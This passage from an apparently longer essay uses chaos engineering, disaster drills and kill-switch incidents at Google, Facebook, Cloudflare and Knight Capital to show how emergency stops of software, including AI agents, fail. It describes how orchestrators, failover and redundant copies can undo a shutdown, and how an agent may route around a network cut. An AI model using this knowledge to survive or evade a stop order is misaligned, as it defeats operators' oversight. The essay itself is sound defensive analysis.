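MA-Mesh detected every killed agent, and in a harsher run with a termination rate of 60% it still completed 68% of the tasks. This is an excellent result for resilience, but the ranking reverses for someone trying to stop the agents, because killing the single agent ends its work while killing members of MA-Mesh barely slows it.

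Lee and colleagues simulated crashes, though, and did not try to halt the whole system. They also assume that the monitoring programs and the meta-agent stay available throughout, so their figures don't cover what happens when an operator kills the meta-agent, which a real stop would probably have to do first.

### A system that survives its own shutdown

The same conflict arises in ordinary cloud software. A large service may run in thousands of containers, packages that each hold a program and what it needs to run. The operator tells an orchestrator, such as Kubernetes, how many copies should exist, say 20, and it keeps checking the number running and starts more when any are missing. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024), a review of 96 sources, describes engineers who kill random containers to check that this automatic restart works.

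Suppose the 20 containers run an AI agent that has begun deleting customers' files, and an operator kills them all. The orchestrator finds none running and, because its target is 20, starts 20 new ones, perhaps within seconds. This recovery would pass a demanding chaos test, but here it undoes the shutdown. The operator may not notice, because the containers she killed are gone. To stop the agent, she has to set the target to zero. Even then the agent may restart, because many companies use deployment tools that regularly reapply a saved configuration, which would set the target back to 20.

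Failover can undo a stop in a similar way. If a service runs in three regions that each handle a third of the requests, and a stop order reaches only one, the other two each take on half the requests and customers notice nothing. This would be a perfect result in a Chaos Kong exercise, but the stop would not have reduced the service's total activity.

One difficulty with cutting an agent's network connection is that, to the agent, the cut looks like the network failures that researchers inject to test recovery. An agent does well in those tests by finishing its task anyway, which may mean retrying later or by another route.

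Spare copies also make a program harder to stop completely, because the stop has to work on every copy. At Salem, by contrast, opening either of two breakers was enough to trip the reactor, so the second breaker made a successful stop more likely. If each copy of a program independently has a 1% chance of failing to stop, all of them will stop 97% of the time with three copies, 37% of the time with 100, and about once in 23,000 attempts with 1,000. If the copy still running is an orchestrator, it can restart the rest.

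The common tools do not test for this problem. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes the main fault-injection tools for Kubernetes as ways to verify that systems withstand particular failures. A company could use them regularly without learning whether it can turn its system off.

### Turning the experiment round

Most of the method still works if engineers reverse the prediction.

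| Part of the method | Chaos experiment | Shutdown test |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Videos started per second | Work done by the programs under test |
| Prediction | No difference between the groups | Work falls to zero in the test group and stays there; the control group carries on |
| What engineers inject | A crash, a delay or an error | The real stop order, by its real route |
| Scope | About 1% of users | Canary workloads first, then larger parts of the system |
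| Reason to abort | The test group suffers | The control group suffers |

A canary workload is a harmless job that testers run only to check whether a stop order reaches it. Engineers could run 20 such jobs in containers under the same orchestrator and restart rules as the real ones, with each container writing a number to a log every second. The numbers should stop after the stop order. If new containers start, numbers will appear in the log again, so testers can detect a restart that they would miss if they checked only a list of killed containers.

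The prediction needs a duration as well as a value. By default, Kubernetes lengthens the pause between restarts of a container that keeps failing, up to five minutes. An engineer who checks after one minute may mistake such a pause for a shutdown. The observation period has to be longer than the slowest automatic restart, including one triggered by a deployment tool that reapplies settings once an hour.

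The control group shows whether the stop order affects programs it should have left alone. It also guards against mistaking another failure for a successful stop. If a network fault silences both groups during the test, the stop order may have done nothing.

Limited scope is the hardest part to transfer. ChAP can fail the bookmarks service for 1% of users because each user's requests are separate. An orchestrator serves every container it manages, so it can't be halted for only 1% of them. Stopping 20 canaries is a useful test of whether the orchestrator carries out a stop command, but it doesn't test whether anyone can halt the orchestrator when it is causing the trouble. Engineers could build a second orchestrator for that test, but its settings might differ from those of the live one.

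### The argument over testing in production

Practitioners disagree about running experiments on live systems. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 blog posts and other practitioner sources published between 2019 and early 2024. Of these, 35 stressed containing the impact of experiments, but only 16 stressed running them in production, one of the method's four founding principles. Most of the sources came from companies that sell software, so the sample isn't neutral, but vendors of chaos tools have little reason to exaggerate the dangers.

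One objection to live experiments is that they can harm customers who never agreed to take part. The harm is much greater when a hospital loses its records system than when a viewer loses a film for an evening. Another objection is that a responsible company will run only the experiments it expects to pass, as Monocle does, and so will learn least about its weakest parts. Opponents of live testing therefore prefer to use a copy of the system, where engineers can try dangerous faults and practise restoring service. Some supporters of live testing would also start with a copy.

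Basiri and colleagues reply that no copy of the live system reproduces everything. In one case they describe, a service returned a temporary error, and another program stored it and sent it to everyone who made the same request. Such a failure depends on how several services interact under real traffic. Simulated customers behave differently from real ones, and the copy's settings drift from those of the live system. Monocle's results also weaken the objection about safe experiments, since it ran only those it classified as safe and still found faults that the services' owners had not expected.

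I find the reply convincing for small faults.

It is weaker for a complete shutdown, because stopping an entire AI service cuts off all its users at once. A company can instead stop everything in a copy of the service, and stop one region at a time in production. In the regional test, failover would move the region's work elsewhere and hide whether the stop had worked. Engineers would have to disable failover and then prove that they had restored it, as was done with the fuse in Rosa's breaker test.

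## Game days at Amazon and Google, and Facebook's storm drills

Netflix's software starts, measures and aborts its experiments automatically, so they reveal little about whether people can find the right phone number or agree to shut something down. Game days test people as well as machines. Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, created them at Amazon in the early 2000s, and Google and Facebook later built their own programmes. All three companies switched off or disconnected whole data centres to practise keeping their services running through a disaster.

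### How a game day runs

In a talk summarised in USENIX's *GameDay*, Robbins recommended that the first game days use small failures, announced in advance so that teams can prepare. Once people trust the process, they can move on to whatever everyone is most afraid to turn off, such as a full data centre.

At Amazon, Robbins told staff months ahead that a large exercise was coming, but not which data centre it would hit or exactly when. The organisers then actually cut the power. For one exercise he scripted a fire minute by minute, and the organisers phoned the operations staff, posing as building workers, to report its spread. Some exercises knocked out the monitoring that staff would have used to notice the failure. Robbins also wanted the drills realistic enough to expose machines that administrators were privately keeping for emergencies.

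Teams that know an exercise is coming repair what they can beforehand. This makes the company safer, but the exercise then measures how a prepared company performs, so its results will understate the probability of failure on demand on an ordinary day.

Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, began in 2006 with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) sets out its rules. Technical staff from several teams review every test beforehand, and each test needs a plan for reversing it. During the event, which lasts several days, staff in a command centre monitor all the tests and can call off any that goes wrong. The organisers keep some experts and leaders out of the response to find out whether everyone else can manage without them.

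A team that already knows its service would fail a test can exempt it, but the exemption counts as a failure. A company testing a shutdown could apply the same rule to systems it considers too delicate to stop.

Google also appointed observers, called proctors, who followed the responders' messages. Participants filed a bug report for everything they found broken, including procedures, and the organisers spent about two weeks turning the reports into a list of repairs. Later exercises repeated some of the tests that had gone badly, which could show whether the repairs had worked.

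### What Google learned about its own procedures

One DiRT scenario was an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers took down a nearby data centre and disconnected the headquarters from the network. Several of the faults they found had little to do with software.

In Google's first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. On another call, someone put the conference on hold and everyone had to listen to the music. The first exercise could not have revealed the limit of 40 because only one person called. One fault along a stop path can hide another, so a single drill may find only the first.

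Approvals also broke down. An internal system for approving requests moved to another site as planned, but everyone who could give the important approvals was in Mountain View and out of reach. Only they could appoint substitutes. At a data centre running on generators, staff needed to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approval. Google had a documented process for emergency spending, but the staff did not know where to find it. An employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his personal credit card.

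Other faults arose because the outage had also disabled the tools for responding to it. To send alerts to offices abroad, engineers had to change a setting in a system that was down. In a separate exercise, Google switched off the building that housed its paging system. Pages piled up, and when the organisers reversed the test, staff received thousands at once and could not tell the real ones from those caused by the drill.

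Krishnan, who ran DiRT, acknowledges that it caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue. She gives examples of the faults such drills uncover but no failure rates, so her account doesn't show how common those faults are.

### Facebook's drain tests

In October 2012 Hurricane Sandy passed within 30 miles of one of Facebook's three main data centre sites. @Scale's *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (2023), an account by the company's engineers, says that Facebook was not prepared to lose any of the three, and that another site, a few hundred miles from the storm, held all of its primary databases. The company began a disaster programme. By 2014, according to AIwire (2016), a dedicated team called Project Storm was running drills, starting with small shutdowns.

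The drills became large enough to involve much of the company. SiliconANGLE (2016) reports that even the staff who restocked the kitchens at headquarters learned from signs on the walls when one was coming. The team forgot to warn other offices about one drill, and staff there were surprised to see problems with the traffic.

*Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook came to do some of this routinely, using a program of the same name that drains a data centre by redirecting its work to others. The program follows a runbook, a list of tasks with rules about their order. To drain a messaging service, for example, it first sends new conversations elsewhere. When the number of open connections has fallen below a threshold, it closes the rest so that users reconnect to another site. Each task can have one check before it starts and another to confirm that it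 succeeded, for example that traffic has reached zero. If a check fails, Maelstrom stops and waits for a person.

By 2018 Facebook was running two kinds of exercise with it. Several times a week, at varying times of day, an automated drain test emptied whichever data centre had gone longest without one. About every three months, a storm test also stopped the copying of data and cut the data centre off from the network. With 12 data centres and three drain tests a week, for example, each site would be drained only once every four weeks.

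The first drain tests covered only the web servers, took more than 10 hours and were interrupted many times. Four years later, Facebook could drain the web servers in about 10 minutes and restore them in 50. Draining everything that users see took under 40 minutes, and draining all services took 110. Regular testing explains only part of the improvement, since the engineers were building Maelstrom over the same period. But Veeraraghavan and colleagues report that before the regular tests, real disasters often took longer to handle because the tools had "atrophied" while the software around them changed.

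The tests also exposed dependencies that nobody had recorded. In one, operators restored web traffic 55 minutes into the test while a service it relied on was still drained. Errors rose with the traffic and continued until the operators restored that service, more than five hours later. The engineers then added the dependency to the runbook.

Practice helped in real incidents, and Facebook used Maelstrom in more than 100 of them. In one, a settings change crashed every copy of a search program in one data centre. Alerts reached the operators within 2 minutes, Maelstrom drained the service in 7 minutes, and finding the cause took 20 minutes. The operators limited the damage before they understood the fault, as an emergency stop is meant to allow.

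All of this assumed, as Veeraraghavan and colleagues state, that a disaster affects only part of the company's infrastructure, because a drain needs a healthy data centre to receive the work. The assumption is reasonable for hurricanes, but for faulty software and settings it depended on the company releasing each change to one location at a time.

### The outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook's backbone, a private network of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable, connects its data centres. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021) describes how the company's own engineers took the backbone down. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to measure how much backbone capacity was available, and it disconnected the entire network. Facebook had an audit tool that should have blocked such a command, but a bug let it through.

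The command revealed a hidden failure in the audit tool. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, Facebook's spokesman had nothing to add to the published account. Johnny Young, a cybersecurity specialist the magazine consulted, found it alarming that one tool could be a single point of failure. If Facebook's account was accurate, he said, an intruder could have taken down the whole network with one command.

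A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run servers for the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a computer. Each site announces to the rest of the internet how to reach its DNS servers. Facebook had programmed the sites to withdraw this announcement if they lost contact with the data centres, because that normally means the site has a bad connection. When the backbone went down, every site lost contact at once and withdrew its announcement. The DNS servers were still working, but nobody could reach them. As at Salem, a single cause affected several safeguards, but here it triggered them instead of disabling them.

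Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by the head of Meta's reliability team, puts the outage at about six hours. (Facebook renamed itself Meta later that October.) Much of the delay came from the difficulty of getting in:

- The engineers could not reach the data centres in the usual way, because the network was down.
- Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate needed DNS.
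- The out-of-band network, a separate route kept for when the main one fails, was down too.
- Engineers therefore had to travel to the data centres, where the security was designed to keep people out. Even someone standing in front of a router would find it hard to modify.

Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's login. Facebook's account mentions neither problem. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*, a critique by an internet infrastructure research group, lists locked offices among the more fanciful reports.

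By the time the engineers restored the backbone, power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have overloaded the electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook credits its storm drills with giving staff the experience to increase the load gradually, and no further system-wide failure followed.

The company acknowledged a gap in its drills: "we've never previously run a storm that simulated our global backbone being taken offline". Earlier storms had isolated data centres and regions while the rest of the network stayed up, so running them more often would not have exposed the problem. The practice helped with the restart, because bringing back one region resembles bringing back all of them, but it had not prepared engineers to gain access without their network and tools, which had remained available in every earlier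 storm.

### Recovery tools that depend on the failed system

APNIC Labs recommended that Facebook separate the systems that control its service from the service itself, giving them their own infrastructure, network routes and domain names. Facebook already had a separate route, but it failed when the company needed it, and the company did not explain why in its account.

A company can test much of this without taking down its backbone. An engineer can block a laptop from the normal network, the internal DNS and the usual login, and then try to reach a router by the emergency route. Another can visit a data centre unannounced and time how long it takes to reach a machine and change its settings. The laptop test would probably have found the fault if Facebook's emergency route relied on its DNS. It would have missed any reliance on the backbone's own cables or routers, because the backbone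 would have been up during the test.

Facebook argued that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That tradeoff is fair when a delay means a few more hours without social media, but worse for an emergency stop, because the harm continues while engineers try to get into the building. Losing contact with a data centre does not halt the machines inside it; Facebook's DNS servers kept running while they were unreachable. Someone trying to stop a harmful program in one of those buildings on 4 October might have waited as long as the people trying to repair the network.

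### Switching off a whole region

Until the winter of 2022, Facebook's drills had disconnected regions from the network but never shut one down completely. Then a European electricity supplier looked likely to ask one of Meta's data centres to cut its power use by between 50% and 100%. Meta responded by developing an exercise called the Power Storm, described by @Scale, in which engineers move all work out of a region, shut down every service in it, switch off the servers, and then bring everything back.

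In the first version, the shutdown signal stopped the orchestrator managing the shutdown before it had finished, leaving other services running with nothing to stop them. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) calls this the "boomerang" problem. Meta solved it by letting the orchestrator's own services ignore power-related shutdown signals.

Restarting was also a problem, because no service in a region can start without the orchestrator. If any part of the orchestrator comes to depend on one of those services, neither can start. Meta now runs automated tests for such circular dependencies before it releases new software. It also keeps a recovery kit that can start the orchestrator by itself, in case the tests miss one.

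In its newest exercise, Meta cuts the power to a region without preparation, and engineers wait about as long as they would in a real incident before redirecting the work. They worked up to this from regions not yet in use and copies of live regions, then the smallest live regions, and finally large ones.

| Exercise | What happens to the site | When |
|---|---|---|
| Drain test | Its work moves elsewhere; the machines stay on | Several a week by 2018 |
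| Storm test | Its work moves elsewhere, data copying stops, and engineers cut it off from the network | Every three months by 2018 |
| Power Storm | Engineers empty the region, stop every service and switch off the servers | Since the winter of 2022 |
| Instantaneous PowerLoss Storm | The power goes off without preparation, and engineers redirect the work afterwards | Announced in June 2026 |

The most recent storm drills have mostly tested storage and databases, and Meta plans to extend them to regions that are serving users. By 2023 it was also running tests that disconnected two regions at once.

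Meta's remedy for the boomerang problem suits a power cut because the orchestrator will stop anyway when the electricity does. It would not be enough for an operator trying to halt a dangerous program while the power stayed on, because the orchestrator would ignore the signal and could still start the program again. The operator would need a second order that stops the orchestrator last, and would need to test that order too.

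## Software kill switches at Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025

Meta's Power Storm turns off a whole region. Most software stops disable only one feature while everything around it keeps running, and engineers use them far more often. In 2025, a kill switch of this kind ended an outage at Google Cloud, and another caused an outage at Cloudflare. Google's switch took 40 minutes to reach every region, and some customers waited hours longer for service to recover.

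### A setting that running programs check

A software kill switch lets engineers turn off a feature without replacing the program on thousands of machines, which takes time because they have to build a new version, distribute it and restart every copy. Programmers write the program to check a setting before using the feature. To turn the feature off, an engineer changes the setting, a distribution system copies the new value to every machine, and the running programs skip the feature.

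Companies use similar settings, called feature flags, to introduce features gradually. An engineer turns the flag on for one region or a few users, watches for errors and then turns it on for more. New versions of software usually go out in stages too, so that a bad one harms only the first few users.

Kill switches are often exempt from staged rollout. Engineers usually use them to end harm that has already begun, and a staged order would let the harm continue wherever the order had not yet arrived. Turning a feature off also seems safer than turning one on, since the program should go back to working without it. Cloudflare, whose network delivers websites and filters out attacks on them, sends kill switch orders through a global configuration system that also carries other settings. According to Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), a customer's settings change reaches 90% of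 the company's servers within seconds.

### Google's red button

Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to those services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs the program separately and has its own database of quota policies, but Google copies policy changes to all regions almost instantly.

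Ventrata, which relies on Google Cloud, reproduced Google's incident report for its customers in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The report traces the outage to a quota check that Google added on 29 May 2025. Google released it region by region and saw no errors, because the new code ran only when a policy called for it, and no policy did yet. The code had a kill switch, which Google calls a red button, but no feature flag or proper error handling.

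At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed in all regions at once when it reached the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) collects Google's posts from that day and afterwards, which fill in the later part of the timeline.

| Time since the start | Event |
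|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers begin working on the problem |
| Within 10 minutes | They find the cause and start preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to send |
| Within 40 minutes | It has reached all regions, and the smaller ones begin to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
| About 2 hours | Every region except us-central1, in Iowa, has recovered |
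| 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours | us-central1 recovers |
| About 7½ hours | The last product, an AI prediction service, recovers |

The range for Iowa comes from two Google figures. The preliminary report puts the end of the incident at 13:49, three hours after the start. The final report gives "up to ~2h 40 mins" for Iowa but doesn't say when that period began. It almost certainly began at the start of the incident, because counting from the end of the red button's rollout would put Iowa's recovery at about 14:09, after the incident had officially ended.

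Using the switch took about half an hour, with 15 minutes to prepare it and 15 to send it out. The faulty policy had reached the same regions within seconds. Google did not explain the difference or say whether anyone had ever tried this red button. A timed trial on a harmless policy would have shown in advance that the switch took 15 minutes to prepare.

Google argued that a feature flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein asks in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) how Google could know that, since the code had already been in live regions for two weeks without failing. His doubt seems justified, because a flag would have helped only if someone had also run the new code on a policy with blank fields.

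The outage also disabled Google's public status page, so Google took an hour to post its first notice. Some customers had lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud, and they would have struggled to confirm that a stop order of their own had taken effect.

### Why restarting took longer than stopping

The red button stopped Service Control from running the faulty check. Service Control's servers then had to restart, and they all depended on the regional policy database. In Iowa and some other large regions, so many restarted at once that they overloaded the database.

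Suppose 1,000 servers start together and the database can answer 100 requests a second. If every server that fails tries again exactly one second later, the database keeps facing bursts of hundreds of requests, and an overloaded database often answers fewer than usual. The standard remedy is randomised exponential backoff, in which each server waits a random time before trying again and the maximum wait doubles after every failure, from 1 second to 2, 4, 8 and 16. With waits spread over 16 seconds, all 1,000 servers together would send only about 60 requests a second. Service Control lacked this feature, so engineers limited how many servers started at once and sent some traffic to other databases.

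An ordinary test of the red button would have missed the problem, because when an engineer turns off a quota check on a quiet day, no servers have crashed and none need to restart. Hochstein says that systems generally behave differently during recovery and that this behaviour is very hard to test. A company can test it, though, if it is willing to stop a program throughout a large region and restart it under load. Facebook's storm drills had given its staff that kind of practice before the 2021 outage.

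Restarting a system can take longer than stopping it, even when the restart goes well. In October 2026 one of Google's London data centres lost power. Power returned to the data halls at 08:20 local time, but engineers held back customer traffic until 11:45 while storage devices recovered, then let it in gradually (Google Cloud, 2026).

### A kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's filter applies rules to each incoming request. A typical rule blocks, logs or skips the requests that match it. An "execute" rule instead runs another set of rules, and Cloudflare used one to test new rules before releasing them.

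According to Cloudflare's incident report (2025), engineers were gradually increasing the amount of each request that the filter could examine, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, when they noticed that their internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers, so they turned it off with the kill switch. They followed the written procedure and had used the switch several times before, but nobody had ever applied it to an execute rule.

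The program correctly skipped the rule. When it assembled the results, however, it tried to fill in a record that didn't exist because the skipped rule would have created it. The request failed and the visitor got an error. The bug had been in the code for many years.

Cloudflare sent the order at 08:47 UTC, and within a minute it had reached the whole network. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and by 09:12 all traffic was normal. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and hit customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. (*Code Orange* gives the figure as 28% of applications, which is a different quantity. The incident report is the more specific of the two.)

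Recovery was immediate because the fault made individual requests fail without crashing the servers, so the servers did not need a mass restart. After declaring the incident, staff spent 21 minutes finding the cause and preparing the reversal, which took one minute to send. Cloudflare later acknowledged that its security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed.

Hochstein had proposed six months earlier that most major incidents in very reliable systems involve either a manual attempt to fix something minor or unexpected behaviour in a part meant to improve reliability. Cloudflare's outage fits both descriptions. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), Hochstein still calls himself "a huge fan of killswitches", because engineers need ways to change a running system when it does something unexpected.

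### Testing a switch on every kind of target

Cloudflare's earlier uses of the switch succeeded, but they showed only that it worked on the kinds of rule involved. Testing it more often on those rules would not have helped. The formula λτ/2 describes faults that develop between tests, and this fault was present from the beginning.

Suppose a company tests a switch every week, and the switch develops a hidden failure once every ten years on average. The average probability that it fails on demand is then about 0.1%. If one use in 50 involves a target on which the switch has a built-in bug, it will fail on another 2% of uses, however often the company tests it on other targets.

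The remedy is to list the kinds of target and test the switch on each. Cloudflare's report lists four kinds of rule. The company was running two versions of the program that applies them, an older one written in Lua and a replacement written in Rust, and only the older one failed. That leaves at least eight combinations to test. Engineers could create a harmless rule of each kind, use the switch to turn it off in each version, and send ordinary requests through. A new kind of rule would need its own test before release.

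The kill switch did stop the execute rule, so a test that checked only for that would have passed. To find the fault, testers would have had to check whether visitors still received the web page. They would also have needed a realistic customer set-up, because the fault affected only customers who used Cloudflare's standard package of managed rules.

The London power cut had a similar cause. Backup generators should start when the mains supply fails, but one of the site's two supply cables was out of use for repairs, with its breaker open. The controller measured voltage on the disconnected cable, registered a healthy supply and never started the generators. Tests with both cables in use would not have found this fault. Google had begun the repairs because of problems in a generator test five days earlier. It has since had staff at the site practise the updated emergency procedure twice every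 shift.

### Fast delivery or staged delivery

Alerts came within three minutes, so a staged rollout that limited the order to a few servers for the first five minutes would have caught Cloudflare's bug. Leaving the testing tool on for that long would have done no harm. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant delivery is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

If an emergency stop order goes out in five stages ten minutes apart, the last group of machines keeps running for 40 minutes after the first has stopped. That delay may be acceptable for a faulty web filter, but much less so for a program that is deleting customers' files.

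A staged rollout also depends on somebody noticing the harm. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a change that mistakenly stopped Cloudflare from announcing some customers' internet addresses, making their services unreachable. The change went through customers a few at a time, and engineers reversed it after about 50 minutes, before it had reached them all. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. Restoring the last of them took more than four hours. Cloudflare says the incident lasted 6 hours 7 minutes, but the start and end times it gives, 17:56 and 23:03, are 5 hours 7 minutes apart.

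A company can keep both routes, staging ordinary changes and reserving instant delivery for emergencies. I think this is the right arrangement, but it turns the fast route into standby equipment, which can fail without anyone noticing. Cloudflare's fast route carried routine changes every day, so a fault in its delivery would soon have shown. If a route is used only in emergencies, engineers would need to send regular test orders through it to canary workloads.

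### The repairs and their state in 2026

Google froze changes to Service Control and promised several repairs. It would roll out globally copied data in stages, put feature flags on all changes to critical programs, add randomised backoff, and keep its monitoring and status pages working during an outage. Google gave no dates for this work and appears not to have announced since whether it is finished. By contrast, its report on the London power cut gives dates for many of the repairs.

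On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini AI models caused errors for business customers for 1 hour 58 minutes. Google then promised mandatory checks during rollouts. The change may have fallen outside the 2025 promises, which concerned critical programs and globally copied data, but as in 2025, a new setting triggered code that could not handle certain inputs.

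Cloudflare set a deadline of the end of March 2026 for the work and announced on 1 May that it was complete. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes in stages, monitors their effect and automatically reverses them if something goes wrong. Cloudflare also built backup access to 18 key services, and on 7 April more than 200 staff took part in a drill that used it. The work itself caused the February outage. ITPro's *Cloudflare outage explained* quotes the company's explanation that the faulty change was meant to replace a manual process with a safer automated one.

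This account comes from Cloudflare itself, and the change it describes is a little narrower than the plan. In December the company promised staged configuration changes for all production systems; in May it said that changes no longer go out instantly "in most cases". Snapstone can handle settings like the one that caused the December outage, but teams decide what to put into it, for example after a review identifies a danger. Nobody had identified the kill switch as a danger before the outage. Moving to Rust would have prevented the December bug, but a Rust program that failed to handle an error caused a longer Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025.

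Several of these repairs would hinder an emergency stop. Both companies now favour failing open, which means letting requests through when a check fails. That suits a quota check, but it would leave a dangerous program running if the failed check was meant to decide whether the program could continue. Cloudflare's servers also keep their old settings when they cannot read new ones, so a garbled stop order would have no effect. Automatic reversal is the most troublesome, because monitoring designed for a busy service would flag a successful shutdown as a fault and trigger its reversal. A canary test should therefore run through the repaired system with the monitoring switched on.

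## Kill switches and trading halts in financial markets

No single company controls a stock market the way Google and Cloudflare controlled the networks that carried their stop orders. Many independent firms trade through competing exchanges, and a halt works only if all of them obey it at nearly the same time, so American exchanges rehearse halts four times a year. Each firm also needs a way to stop its own trading programs, which one of the largest American brokers lacked in 2012.

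### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated after SMARS went out of control. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the trouble to Power Peg, a feature that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

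In 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked whether Power Peg had filled a customer's order, and did not retest the feature. Nobody used Power Peg, so the fault stayed hidden for seven years. In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

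Knight had released the code to a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. As with Google's quota check, the staged release revealed no problems, because the programme that would use the code had not started.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had lost the counter that tracked filled orders, so it kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already filled. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

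From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average rate, the unwanted trades would have passed it in about a second. The monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

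Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Its technology staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. Facebook's operators, by contrast, could drain a faulty data centre before investigating the fault.

One of Knight's attempted repairs made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a common first response, and it ended Cloudflare's outage in December 2025. But Knight's incoming orders still carried the flag, which triggered Power Peg in the older software on those seven servers.

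A tabletop exercise might have prevented much of the loss. Asking Knight's managers and technicians who could disconnect SMARS, and on what evidence, would have revealed the missing procedure within minutes. If the loss grew at a steady rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

Knight did run other tests. In October 2011 it rehearsed its disaster recovery over a weekend using test data. One trading desk was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Like the missing padlock at Buncefield, this was a failure to restore normal conditions after a test. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved, but it did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

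### What the rules require firms to test

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which dates from November 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above preset limits. Brokers must review how well these controls work at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

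Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error, it said only that Knight had "processes" for complying. More seriously, in the review behind the certificate, compliance staff had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal missing ones. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Staff also disagreed about whether some of the review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or just confirm that they existed.

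Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires any firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. Its compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

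Some firms asked ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, whether they needed a single kill switch for all their trading. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to combine several switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can withdraw all its orders at once. A firm with five trading systems could therefore comply with five switches, but its tests should time how long the shutdown instruction takes to reach the last one.

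The EU rules require a firm to assess itself every year. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors check it, and senior managers approve it. The firm must fix any problems found. As part of the assessment, it must test whether its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it handled in the past six months.

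Load matters because an emergency often produces traffic that slows the tools for ending it, as happened when Knight's monitoring screen lagged just when the staff needed it. Twice the recent peak is still an arbitrary test load, and a runaway program could exceed it.

The stress tests must not affect live trading, and firms must use a separate environment to test whether they can switch off an algorithm in a stressed market. This protects other investors, but the objection Netflix's engineers raised to testing on copies applies here too. A correct copy of SMARS would have passed any test of the new code, because the server the technician missed existed only in the live system.

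Cancelling orders would have done little for Knight Capital, because its unwanted orders were quickly turning into trades and the program would have replaced any that Knight cancelled. A test that checks only whether existing orders disappear can therefore pass while the program keeps sending new ones. Testers would also need to switch the algorithm off, then watch for further orders.

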